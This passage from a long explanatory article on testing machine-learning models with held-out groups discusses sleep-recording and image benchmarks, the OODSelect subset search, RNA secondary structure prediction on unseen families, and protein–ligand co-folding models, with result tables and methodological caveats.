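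This evidence is indirect, because adjusting a whole network can also damage features that were useful for the new group. But the choice of pretraining clearly affects which methods look best. Yu and colleagues switched to a network pretrained on images without labels and, where the data allowed, used more than one test group. Of the ten training methods they compared, one then rose from seventh place to second and another fell from third to eighth. The new ranking also agreed better with the ranking for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining without labels only partly solves the problem, because the network is still trained on the photographs.

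### When the held-out group is simply harder

Some groups, like those in the police-stop records, are hard to predict even for a model that has trained on them. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues account for this by training a second model with the held-out group included and testing it on other examples from that group. The difference between the two models' scores on the group is a better estimate of how much leaving it out hurt performance.

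One dataset contains brain recordings of 41 sleepers, grouped by which of five machines made the recording. The task is to identify the stage of sleep.

| Machine | Accuracy with the machine in training | Accuracy with the machine held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.3% | 68.9% | 9.3 |
| B | 78.1% | 62.0% | 16.2 |
| C | 63.4% | 40.1% | 23.3 |
| D | 78.7% | 73.1% | 5.6 |
| E | 77.1% | 70.1% | 7.0 |

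Leaving machine C out of training accounts for only about 23 of the 38 points between the 40% on machine C and the 78% that models reach on familiar machines. The other 15 or so remain even when machine C is in training.

Even those 23 points may not be due to the machine. The five people recorded on machine C had an average age of 73, while the averages for the other machines ranged from 26 to 37. Holding out machine C therefore also holds out nearly all the old people, so the test can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of age. The control can also mislead if pieces of one person's night end up in both training and test data, because the model may then do well by recognising the person, which would make the effect of omission look too large.

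The sleep data also show that testing on five groups gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on others. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.8% with an error of 0.6 percentage points, but that error covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same five machines. If the five machines were a random sample of all such machines, a standard 95% interval for the average accuracy across all of them would run from about 46% to 79%, and repeating the training more often would not narrow it.

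### Accuracy on the line

Often nobody can test models on the new group, so the practical question is whether the model with the best ordinary score is also the best choice for that group. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared each one's accuracy on its training distribution with its accuracy on a shifted one. They converted the accuracies to a scale based on the bell curve, on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On that scale, in most comparisons, the models lay close to a single straight line, whatever their type, size or length of training.

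Models can fall on a line of this kind and still be less accurate on the new data than on familiar data. Suppose a shift subtracts 0.5 from every model's score on the converted scale. The models would keep their ranking, but all would lose accuracy. A model with 90% on familiar data would get 78% on the new data, and one with 99% would get 97%.

The line fit best on tests that did not leave out a group. It accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on new test sets that imitated the original one, and 98% on the satellite images, which were newer but came from the same regions. On images from wildlife cameras in new places, it accounted for 88% of the variation among pretrained models and only 54% among models trained from scratch. The pattern largely disappeared on tumour slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about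 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Accuracy on the line is therefore well supported for mild shifts, but a much weaker guide to groups that a model has never seen. The relation can even reverse when a shortcut, such as the background behind the cows and camels, helps on the training groups and misleads on the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on the tumour slides. They took ten copies of a network and retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. Within nearly every copy, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The effect disappeared when they plotted all ten copies together at a single training length, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found some reversal in four of five further datasets.

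Comparisons based on worst-group accuracy can also mislead. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in which the link between a data source and the label changes, and found that worst-group accuracy before the shift poorly predicted worst-group accuracy after it.

### OODSelect and the limits of searching for failures

A line fitted to accuracy on whole test sets can also hide examples that go against the trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a search method, OODSelect, to find them. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the training groups and recorded which held-out examples each model got right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of these examples, of a preset size, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. There are too many subsets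 to check one by one, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as negative as possible.

The search found a reversed subset in all seven test sets, but the subsets varied widely in size. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

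| Test set | All examples | Reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from a new image collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
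| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The subset exceeds half of the test set only for the X-rays, where the correlation was 0.85 across all images and −0.83 on a subset of 50,000.

A search like this can reverse the ranking of two models even when no misleading feature is involved. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 examples right and model B gets 70. Both are right on 55, only A is right on 25, only B is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. Deleting the 25 examples that only A gets right leaves 75, on which A scores 73% and B scores 93%.

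Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a fifth of the models out of the search and computing the final correlations on those alone. A subset that only reflected the accidental errors of some models should not reverse the ranking of others. The reversal also appeared, though with a different strength, when the models used for the search and those used for the final test had entirely different designs. In random subsets of the X-rays, the correlation stayed positive at every size. Together, these results are good evidence that the models share a pattern of failure that the overall score does not show.

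Examples that every model gets right do not affect which model comes out ahead, so a search can add them to enlarge a subset in which the ranking reverses. In the example with models A and B, 60 of the 75 remaining cases do not affect the ranking. We therefore cannot conclude that 77% of the X-rays contain a misleading feature.

We also can't tell from the reversal what caused it. Wrong labels could be one cause. If some X-rays of sick patients are labeled "no finding", a model that reads X-rays better will disagree with those labels more often, and its score on those images will fall. Of the patients in the selected X-rays, 68% had a condition from a certain group affecting the area around the lungs, compared with 61% overall. This suggests some medical pattern but doesn't show what the models were relying on. Automatic descriptions of the selected pictures in other datasets were inconsistent.

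The search also requires the correct labels and the models' answers, so it can't pick out the risky patients at a new hospital in advance. If it finds nothing, a reversed subset may still exist, because adjusting weights in small steps may miss the best solution. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line can be an artifact of combining unlike examples. The selected subsets are useful as extra tests for new models, but they do not show how common such failures are in practice.

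### What a pass establishes

The score on one held-out group estimates how well a model trained on the remaining groups will do on further examples from that group. The average score, after each group has been held out in turn, estimates how well the training method will do on a new group, provided that the tested groups are a fair sample of the groups where it will be used. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) distinguishes the theory of this average from work on the single worst unseen group. A test can show the worst result among the groups it includes, but results may be even worse on a group outside the test.

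Passing on a few held-out groups is weak evidence that a model will work on others, because a few randomly drawn groups can easily miss an unusual kind. A finished model that would fail on 45% of all groups has a 5% chance of passing on five out of five, and one that would fail on 26% has the same chance of passing on ten out of ten. In the sleep data, testing only on machines A, D and E would have given scores between 69% and 73% and missed the 40% score on machine C.

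A model that passes a test on one group may still fail on a new group that differs only slightly more from the training data. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes tests on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of visual noise. The models that did best at one noise level often did much worse than others at a higher level, and in one case the best models lost more than 10% of their accuracy when the noise rose by a single step. Passing a harder test did not guarantee passing easier ones either. Models trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than models trained only on upright ones.

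## RNA folding: a failure found, disputed and retested

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, or base: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and uracil (U). It is often a single strand, which folds back on itself because certain bases attract each other. A pairs with U, G with C, and sometimes G with U. The list of these pairs is the molecule's secondary structure. It guides how the molecule folds in three dimensions, which affects what the molecule does.

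Reading an RNA's sequence is cheap, but determining its structure in a laboratory is slow and expensive. *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* (Sacco, Bussi and Sanguinetti, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.01% of the non-coding RNAs (RNAs that don't encode proteins) in one central database have an experimentally confirmed structure. Researchers therefore use programs that predict the structure from the sequence. Around 2020, several deep-learning programs seemed much more accurate than the older physics-based method, but that lead disappeared when researchers tested them on whole RNA families left out of the training data.

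### Predicting structure from energy

The physics-based method assumes that a molecule settles into its most stable structure, the one with the lowest free energy. It divides a structure into small parts, such as two stacked base pairs or a loop of unpaired bases, and adds up their energies. Researchers measured many of these energies by heating short synthetic RNAs until their base pairs came apart.

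An RNA strand has too many possible structures to check one by one, so the usual programs, RNAstructure and ViennaRNA, find the best structure for every short stretch and combine the results to find the best structure for longer stretches. This takes time proportional to the cube of the strand's length. The standard version of this method can't predict pseudoknots, in which bases inside a loop pair with bases outside it.

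The method finds roughly two-thirds of known base pairs, and newer energy measurements have barely improved it. In *Caveats to Deep Learning Approaches to RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*, Flamm, Wielach and colleagues (2022) take this to suggest that its simplifying assumptions limit its accuracy more than measurement errors do. That left room for improvement by models that learn from known structures.

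The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs that the program found:

F1 = 2 × correct pairs / (predicted pairs + true pairs)

If a molecule has 20 pairs and a program predicts 25, of which 15 are correct, F1 is 30/45, or 0.67. Many studies also count a predicted pair as correct if one of its two bases is off by one position.

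### Families share structures more than sequences

An RNA family is a set of molecules descended from a common ancestor. Evolution tends to preserve their structure even as the sequence changes. For example, a mutation that breaks a G–C pair may do harm, but a second mutation that turns the pair into A–U repairs the structure. After many such double changes, two molecules can have quite different sequences and still fold the same way. In *Deep learning models for RNA secondary structure prediction (probably) do not generalize*, Szikszai, Wise and colleagues (2022) show three transfer RNAs with nearly identical structures, although less than 60% of their sequences match.

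The common precaution of removing training sequences that match a test sequence by more than 80% would therefore leave all three in the data. Some tests did not take even that precaution. The program DMfold was trained and tested on the same four families. Szikszai and colleagues measured how many changes it would take to turn each test structure into the nearest training structure. The average was 14 for DMfold's data and 135 when they held out whole families.

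Accuracy on familiar families also has limited practical value. If a new RNA belongs to a known family, aligning it with its relatives already gives a reliable structure. Predicting from a single sequence matters most when an RNA has no known relatives.

### The 2022 test

Szikszai and colleagues used ArchiveII, a collection of RNAs with well-established structures. After they removed sequences longer than 512 bases, 3,865 molecules in nine families remained. The largest family, 5S ribosomal RNA (rRNA), makes up a third of these, and the five largest make up 95%. The smallest, 23S rRNA, has 15 molecules.

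To show how easily a model can score well on familiar families, they built a small neural network with two layers that scan the sequence for local patterns and two that combine the results. For each base, it estimates the probability p that the base is paired, without saying which partner it has. A formula turns this probability into an energy adjustment, in kilocalories per mole:

adjustment = 1.8 × ln(2 − p) − 0.6

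When p is 1, the adjustment is −0.6, which makes stacked pairs containing that base more stable. When p is 0, it is about +0.65, which makes them less stable. RNAstructure adds these adjustments to its measured energies and finds the best structure as usual.

They first tested this combination on a random five-fold split. They then held out each of the nine families in turn and trained on the other eight, a method they call family-fold cross-validation.

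| Family | Molecules | RNAstructure alone | With network, random split | With network, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5S rRNA | 1,283 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| SRP RNA | 918 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| tRNA | 557 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| tmRNA | 462 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| RNase P RNA | 454 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Group I intron | 74 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 16S rRNA | 67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
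| Telomerase RNA | 35 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 23S rRNA | 15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Mean over families | | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

On the random split, the network raised the mean F1 from 0.60 to 0.72. When the test family was missing from training, the mean fell to 0.50, and the network made RNAstructure's predictions worse for every family. Szikszai and colleagues call the drop from 0.72 to 0.50 a 36% difference because they divide it by the midpoint of the two scores. Relative to 0.72, the drop is 31%.

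The gains on the random split were mostly in the large families. Group I introns did not improve and 23S rRNA got worse, even though both were in the training data. A pooled score, which weights every molecule equally, would raise the random-split result from 0.72 to 0.83 and leave the held-out result at about 0.49.

Training stops when results on a validation set no longer improve, but here that set was a random tenth of the training data. It contained the same families as the rest, so it could not reveal whether the network had transferred well to a missing family early in training and then lost that ability. Szikszai and colleagues tested this by leaving out 5S rRNA and tracking the network's performance on it throughout training. Performance was poor from beginning to end, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

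Results from a deliberately simple network are weak evidence about the best models, so the researchers also tried to retrain published models on the same splits. They succeeded with only two, because much of the training code was missing or broken. MXfold2, which combines a neural network with measured energies, had a mean F1 of 0.51. UFold, which treats the possible base pairs as an image and uses no energies, had 0.44. Both scored below RNAstructure, which had 0.60.

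The test was hard because eight families are very few to learn from, as Szikszai and colleagues acknowledge. It was also lenient in one respect, because part of a tmRNA resembles a tRNA, so holding out either family leaves a relative in the training data.

### Too few kinds of structure

Near-duplicate sequences might have distorted the 2022 results. In *Sequence similarity governs generalizability of de novo deep learning models*, Qiu (2023) combined ArchiveII with a larger collection and removed sequences that were more than 80% identical. Qiu then held out each of nine families in turn and trained six models, including the new SeqFold2D, on the rest.

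Deep models again generally had the highest scores on the training families and the lowest on the held-out family, where physics-based programs usually did best. Models that fitted the training families better tended to do worse on the held-out one. SeqFold2D scored above 0.8 in both training and testing on a random split of the same molecules, so it could learn the task. Qiu could not reproduce the published performance of MXfold2 and UFold, so the results for those two are less certain.

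Qiu also compared test molecules whose sequences were about equally similar to the training data. The models did better on those whose structures were more similar to structures in the training data. This suggests that the models had partly memorised kinds of structure as well as stretches of sequence.

Real families differ in many ways at once, so these tests can't isolate the cause. Flamm and colleagues removed one possible cause, a change in the folding rule, by using the physics-based program RNAfold to supply all the "true" structures. They started with bpRNA, the most widely used training set, which contains over 100,000 RNAs but consists mostly of tRNA and three types of ribosomal RNA. They then generated new sequences to fold into bpRNA's structures, so the resulting data kept the same narrow range.

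They briefly pretrained a copy of an existing deep network on random sequences, then trained it on these data. They tested it on two sets, one with the same range of structures as the training data and one with much more varied structures. To make the varied set, they shuffled the sequences, which kept a similar mix of bases, and refolded them with RNAfold. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. After pretraining, the network scored 0.46 on both sets. After the main training, it scored 0.86 on the familiar structures but only 0.52 on the varied ones.

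Both sets followed the same folding rule, so a difference in the rule cannot explain the gap. The training data covered too few kinds of structure. The missing tropical storms were the same kind of problem, because the physics stayed the same there too.

More varied data did not remove every weakness. When Flamm and colleagues trained the network on random sequences of 70 bases, it predicted too many pairs in longer sequences. The number of true pairs grows in proportion to length, because each base can have only one partner. The number the network predicted grew with the square of the length, because it predicted a roughly constant share of all possible pairs.

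### The reply from language models

Few RNA structures are known, but databases hold millions of RNA sequences. An RNA language model learns from these sequences by predicting hidden bases. Researchers hope this teaches it patterns related to structure. For instance, two distant positions that tend to change together may form a pair. Researchers then train the model further on known structures, a step called fine-tuning.

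Penić, Vlašić and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, RiNALMo, on 36 million non-coding RNA sequences, then fine-tuned it on the nine splits from the 2022 test. Its mean F1 on held-out families was 0.72, compared with 0.59 for RNAstructure in their runs, and it beat RNAstructure on eight of the nine.

| Held-out family | MXfold2 | UFold | RNA-FM | RiNALMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5S rRNA | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
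| SRP RNA | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| tRNA | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| tmRNA | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| RNase P RNA | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Group I intron | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 16S rRNA | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Telomerase RNA | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 23S rRNA | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The exception was telomerase RNA, on which RiNALMo scored 0.12. Telomerase RNAs are the longest molecules in the set, which may be part of the reason, but Penić and colleagues could not explain the failure, or why UFold, one of the weakest models overall, scored 0.80 on the same family.

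Pretraining alone does not explain RiNALMo's success. RNA-FM, an earlier language model, was pretrained in a similar way on about 24 million sequences but averaged only 0.30.

The held-out families may also not have been entirely new to RiNALMo. They were missing from the fine-tuning data, but some of the pretraining sequences came from Rfam, the main catalogue of RNA families, which covers all nine. RiNALMo had therefore probably trained on many relatives of the test molecules, though without their structures. The pretrained model already placed most of the families in separate clusters. The results are useful for a family with many known sequences and no known structures, but they are weaker evidence about an RNA unlike anything in the databases.

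Zablocki, Bugnon and colleagues (2024) partly confirmed the result in an independent comparison, *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction*. They kept the pretrained parameters of six language models fixed and trained the same small prediction network on top of each. The two best models, RiNALMo and ERNIE-RNA, beat the physics-based method on four of the nine held-out families, matched it on two and lost on three. On telomerase RNA, all six models scored below 0.15, while the physics-based method scored 0.45.

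Two other tests in the same comparison were less favourable to the language models. One used bpRNA-new, which consists of families that were added to Rfam after the bpRNA training data were collected. ERNIE-RNA matched the physics-based method at 0.67 on this test, but RiNALMo scored only 0.44. The other used 62 structures determined by X-ray experiments, with only 150 structures available for training and validation. All six language models scored below 0.40, while the physics-based method scored 0.67, and the best language model did hardly better than the same prediction network without pretraining.

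Unlike RiNALMo, ERNIE-RNA has the rules of base pairing built into how it compares positions. This may have helped it on the new families, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those rules.

### The 2026 retest

A more demanding test needs molecules with no recognisable relatives in the training data, and these are rare. In *Deep learning for RNA secondary structure determination*, Szikszai, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched bpRNA's experimentally determined structures and found only 346 with no detectable relation to an Rfam family. Most of those were too short for the search to be reliable, and excluding them left 73.

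The new test set, Archive-NoFam, started from 1,167 experimentally determined structures unrelated to any Rfam family. Discarding those with no secondary structure and picking out the suitable ones by hand left 89 structures, sorted into 47 groups of similar molecules. Eighteen of the groups are aptamers, which are RNAs that bind a particular target molecule. The rest include ribozymes (RNAs that speed up chemical reactions), guide RNAs for gene editing and parts of viruses.

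They averaged the scores within each group so that a group with many structures would not dominate. They also removed structures that overlapped with the models' training data, which lowered the score of SPOT-RNA, a deep network, from 0.743 to 0.702.

| Method | Use of an energy model | Mean F1, ArchiveII families held out | Mean F1, Archive-NoFam |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternaFold | same form, learned parameters | 0.62 | 0.758 |
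| MXfold2 | measured energies plus a network | 0.51 | 0.742 |
| RNAstructure | measured energies only | 0.60 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| RNA-FM | none | 0.30 | 0.710 |
| SPOT-RNA | none | not tested | 0.702 |
| RiNALMo | none | 0.72 | 0.544 |

In the ArchiveII column, only MXfold2, RNA-FM and RiNALMo had training that excluded the test family. The other two methods used their standard parameters.

No deep model did significantly better than RNAstructure or ViennaRNA on the new set. EternaFold, which is not a deep network, scored highest, but its lead could easily be due to chance (P = 0.59 against RNAstructure). Its training data also included more than 20,000 synthetic RNAs, some of which may resemble the aptamers in the test. The only significant difference was that RiNALMo did worse than every other method.

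### Why the two tests disagree

RiNALMo had the best score on ArchiveII but the worst on Archive-NoFam. Pretraining may explain the difference, because the model had probably learned from many sequences related to the ArchiveII families, whereas the molecules in Archive-NoFam had no detectable relatives in Rfam. Its low score on bpRNA-new fits this explanation, although pretraining may have included some of those families too.

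But RNA-FM learned from sequences in much the same way, and its score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The second-stage training data probably matter. In the ArchiveII test, each model learned structures from only eight families. In the 2026 test, both language models had prediction layers trained on bpRNA, which is dominated by a few families but includes far more than eight. Wider coverage could explain why RNA-FM improved, and perhaps why MXfold2 did. It makes RiNALMo's fall harder to explain, and no experiment has yet separated these influences.

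The new molecules may also be easier to predict. RNAstructure, which had no training that could differ between the tests, scored 0.60 on ArchiveII and more than 0.70 on Archive-NoFam, even though the second test did not count pairs that were off by one position as correct. A model's raw scores on the two tests are therefore not comparable. Comparing each model with RNAstructure on the same test is safer. By that standard, RiNALMo was 0.13 ahead on ArchiveII and at least 0.16 behind on Archive-NoFam.

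The new test is too small to detect small differences reliably. Suppose the difference between two methods varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 47 groups, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√47, or about 0.03, so a 95% interval extends about 0.06 either way. The test could easily miss a real advantage of 0.03, but RiNALMo's deficit is too large to be explained by sampling error of this size. Removing overlapping structures makes the intervals somewhat wider.

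The 47 groups are also not a random sample of undiscovered families, because they include only molecules that someone had a reason to study and whose three-dimensional structure could be determined. Many are synthetic. A deep model could still have an advantage, or a serious weakness, on long natural RNAs. Szikszai and colleagues also left out the networks UFold and E2Efold because earlier tests had shown that they transfer poorly. The fairly even scores in the table therefore do not mean that deep models in general have stopped failing on new families.

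### Newer models

Developers of newer models do not always test them on held-out families. In *Scaling RNA Foundation Models Through Iterative Refinement*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) report an F1 of 75.4% for their model Eco-RNA, compared with 75.0% for a smaller version of RiNALMo. But the test set, a standard part of bpRNA, can share families with the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well Eco-RNA works on new families.

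*RIBOSPAN* (2026) uses the nine ArchiveII splits. One version of its model beats a competing method, LIMBER-macro, on seven of the held-out families, and another beats it on six. The overall score averages over all molecules, so 5S rRNA gets a third of the weight and telomerase RNA less than 1%. Averaging this way would raise RiNALMo's score in the earlier test from 0.72 to 0.81, and its failure on telomerase RNA would barely affect the result.

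Another approach widens the training data with chemical probing, an inexpensive experiment that measures how strongly each base reacts with a chemical. Unpaired bases tend to react more. The model RibonanzaNet learned to predict these reactions from more than 800,000 sequences. Sacco and colleagues report that a version fine-tuned to predict structures ranked first in a blind assessment.

Szikszai and colleagues (2026) tested RibonanzaNet's reactivity predictions on 2,678 sequences from two viruses, a bacterium and humans. They compared the predictions with a simple guess, the median reactivity of each of the four bases in the same data source. RibonanzaNet was clearly better on some sources, but no better or worse on others. Some of the experiments used different chemicals from those in its training data, so unfamiliar structures may not be the only reason for the weak results.

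### What the energy model contributes

MXfold2 builds physics into a learned model. Its neural network scores parts of a structure, and the program adds these scores to the measured energies, a combination called thermodynamic integration. An algorithm like the one in RNAstructure then finds the structure with the best total. Training penalises learned scores that move far from the measured energies. Because of this penalty, called thermodynamic regularisation, the model relies on the measured energies unless the training data strongly support different scores.

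The results suggest that using an energy model protects against the worst failures. In the ArchiveII test, MXfold2 scored at least 0.34 on every held-out family, while UFold fell to 0.26 on two of them. On bpRNA-new, other researchers found an F1 as low as 0.036 for E2Efold, which has no energy model, whereas MXfold2's developers reported good results. But these models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test. RNA-FM and SPOT-RNA, which have no energy model, came close to MXfold2 on Archive-NoFam.

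A built-in energy model also gives only partial protection on new families. MXfold2 did worse than RNAstructure on eight of the nine held-out ArchiveII families. The small network in the 2022 test made its adjustments through RNAstructure's own energy model, and they still lowered the mean F1 from 0.60 to 0.50. A physical model can keep predictions plausible, but it can't correct misleading information from the learned part. So far, adding a network to the energy model has not clearly improved on the energy model alone for new families.

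The physics-based programs also depend to some extent on training data. Zablocki and colleagues point out that the programs' developers spent years comparing predictions with known structures and improving the rules. Nobody can now redo that work with one family left out, so the comparison on ArchiveII may somewhat favour the physics-based programs. Archive-NoFam reduces this problem, but some of its structures have been public for years.

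The energy model also makes different errors in different families. RNAstructure's F1 ranges from 0.43 on tmRNA to 0.80 on tRNA. In the 2022 study, Szikszai and colleagues added the same amount of energy to every stacked pair, trying 101 values between −1 and +1 kilocalories per mole. Values from 0.20 to 0.26 significantly improved predictions for tRNA, while predictions for 5S rRNA were best at 0.06 to 0.14. No value improved predictions for 16S rRNA. Values between 0.04 and 0.10 raised the average score for five families and lowered it for the other four. Fitting even this one adjustment to some families could therefore make predictions worse for another.

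Krueger and colleagues have since refitted thousands of the energy parameters at once, as the 2026 paper describes. Their method gives each family equal weight, so that 5S rRNA does not dominate, and keeps the parameters consistent with the melting experiments. The new parameters improved predictions on ArchiveII and agreed better with measured energies. Another held-out test is needed to find out whether they also improve predictions for a family left out of the fitting.

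## Drug binding, cell biology and materials: how new is the held-out group?

An RNA family can be missing from a model's labelled examples and still have many relatives in its pretraining data. A held-out drug molecule, gene or chemical element may also be absent from the training data but so similar to it that a good score is unsurprising. Researchers in these fields have tried to measure how new their test cases are, and the results depend heavily on what they compare.

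### Predicting how a drug binds

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a hollow called a binding pocket. The small molecule is called the ligand, and its position and shape in the pocket are called its pose. Chemists who know the pose can work out which parts of the molecule to change.

Docking, the older method, starts from a known three-dimensional structure of the protein and usually holds it rigid. It tries many poses of the ligand and ranks them with a scoring formula based on physics. Co-folding models predict the protein and the ligand together, from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is the best known, and Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix have similar designs. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the two stages these models share. A large network first builds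 a table of numbers relating each pair of units in the complex. A smaller network then generates atomic positions from that table, starting from random noise. Because the noise differs between runs, researchers often make 25 predictions and keep the one with the highest reliability score from the model.

These models learn from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. It covers thousands of proteins but has only a few ligand-bound structures for most of them.

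### Runs N' Poses

Co-folding models are usually tested on structures released after the training cut-off. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, show that a later release date does little to ensure that a structure differs from the training data. They built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 high-quality complexes released after 30 September 2021, the cut-off for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. About 75% of the ligands scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to something in the training data. In PoseBusters, an older and widely used test set, the share was 87%.

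Their similarity score is pose overlap multiplied by pocket coverage. Pose overlap measures how closely the test ligand's pose matches a training ligand's pose in volume and chemical features. Pocket coverage is the percentage of protein units around the test ligand that line up with units around the training ligand. A training complex therefore counts as similar only if it has a similar pose in a similar pocket. An overlap of 0.9 with 20% coverage gives a score of 18, as does an overlap of 0.2 with 90% coverage. The lowest bin therefore includes both familiar poses in new pockets and new poses in familiar pockets.

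A prediction succeeds if the ligand's atoms lie on average within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, measured by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), and if it closely reproduces the contacts between ligand and protein. For all four models, the success rate fell steadily as similarity to the training data decreased. IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article, describes the decline as nearly linear, down to about 20% for the most novel poses.

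Some of the successes at low similarity involved ligands that appear in more than 100 training complexes, bound to all kinds of protein, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use. When Škrinjar and colleagues removed these ligands, the decline became closer to a straight line. Some proteins were also heavily studied, and one cluster of similar complexes held 171 structures of the coronavirus main protease. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only one complex from each cluster, so a few such proteins were not causing it.

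### Unfamiliar or just difficult

The least similar complexes could simply be harder to predict, as the sleep recordings from machine C were. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this by giving a docking program the protein's true shape and the pocket's true location. The program then did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are not physically unusual. This is a good control for difficulty, but not a fair comparison between the methods, because nobody has the protein's bound shape before solving the structure. When the docking program had to use AlphaFold 3's predicted protein and pocket, its success rate also fell as similarity decreased.

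Another baseline copied the pose of the closest training ligand into a model of the new protein and removed any clashes. It came close to AlphaFold 3 on the more familiar complexes, particularly when only the ligand's position was scored. A blind challenge on the coronavirus main protease had a similar outcome. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that several co-folding entries exceeded 80% success, but a later baseline built from known ligand poses reached about 70%.

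Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that co-folding models largely memorise poses. The baselines show that a model could earn much of the score by copying, but they don't establish that the co-folding models do so. More direct evidence comes from experiments they cite, in which researchers mutated a pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind, and the models' predictions did not reflect the change.

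The failures came more often from misplacing an unfamiliar ligand within the pocket than from the pocket being new. The models usually found the right pocket. Even in the 30–40 bin, which is still low, the test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence and 80% of its pocket with the closest training complex.

Some failures do involve the binding site. Many proteins have a main pocket, where most known ligands bind, and a second, allosteric pocket elsewhere. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters repeated an earlier test with the newer model Boltz-2 and found that it put most allosteric ligands in the main pocket, typically 10 to 20 ångströms from where they belong. The cause may be that the archive has hundreds of ligands in main pockets and only a few in allosteric ones, although Walters notes that nobody has a clear explanation. *ACER*, a method from 2026,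 makes existing models try other pockets and reportedly improves their poses without retraining. If so, the models can place at least some of these ligands correctly when steered away from the main pocket.

A model can also do poorly on a group of complexes that is present in the archive but rare. In *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 on one such group, 122 complexes with functionally unusual pockets. All were released by 2019, so they may have been in its training data. Only 21% of its predictions were both accurate and chemically valid, compared with 74% on a classic set of 85 complexes, most of which were in the training data.

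### Hundreds of new ligands on one protein

A study of Mac1, a different coronavirus protein and a possible target for antiviral drugs, seems to contradict all this. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) determined structures for 551 unpublished ligands bound to Mac1 and judged 489 of the structures good enough to score predictions against.

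| Method | Ligands placed within 2 ångströms |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (docking) | 40% |

The docking program came last even though it used a real Mac1 structure with an earlier ligand bound. AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful correlation with how similar each ligand was to its closest match in the training data. It placed some molecules quite unlike any in the training data to within 1 ångström.

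However, only the ligands were unfamiliar. All 551 bind in the same active site, and up to 326 earlier Mac1 ligands from the same project were public before the models' cut-offs. Most of the new ligands belong to four families with a shared core. A molecule with an unfamiliar outer part can still make the contacts that hundreds of earlier ones made, such as packing against the same ring in the pocket wall.

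The two studies also measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical diagrams, counting shared fragments and finding the largest common piece. Škrinjar and colleagues compared poses inside pockets. Two molecules with quite different diagrams can fill the same space in the same way, so a Mac1 ligand whose diagram is unlike any in the training data may still count as similar on the Runs N' Poses scale. The pocket hardly varies across the Mac1 set, so the set can't show what happens when the pocket changes.

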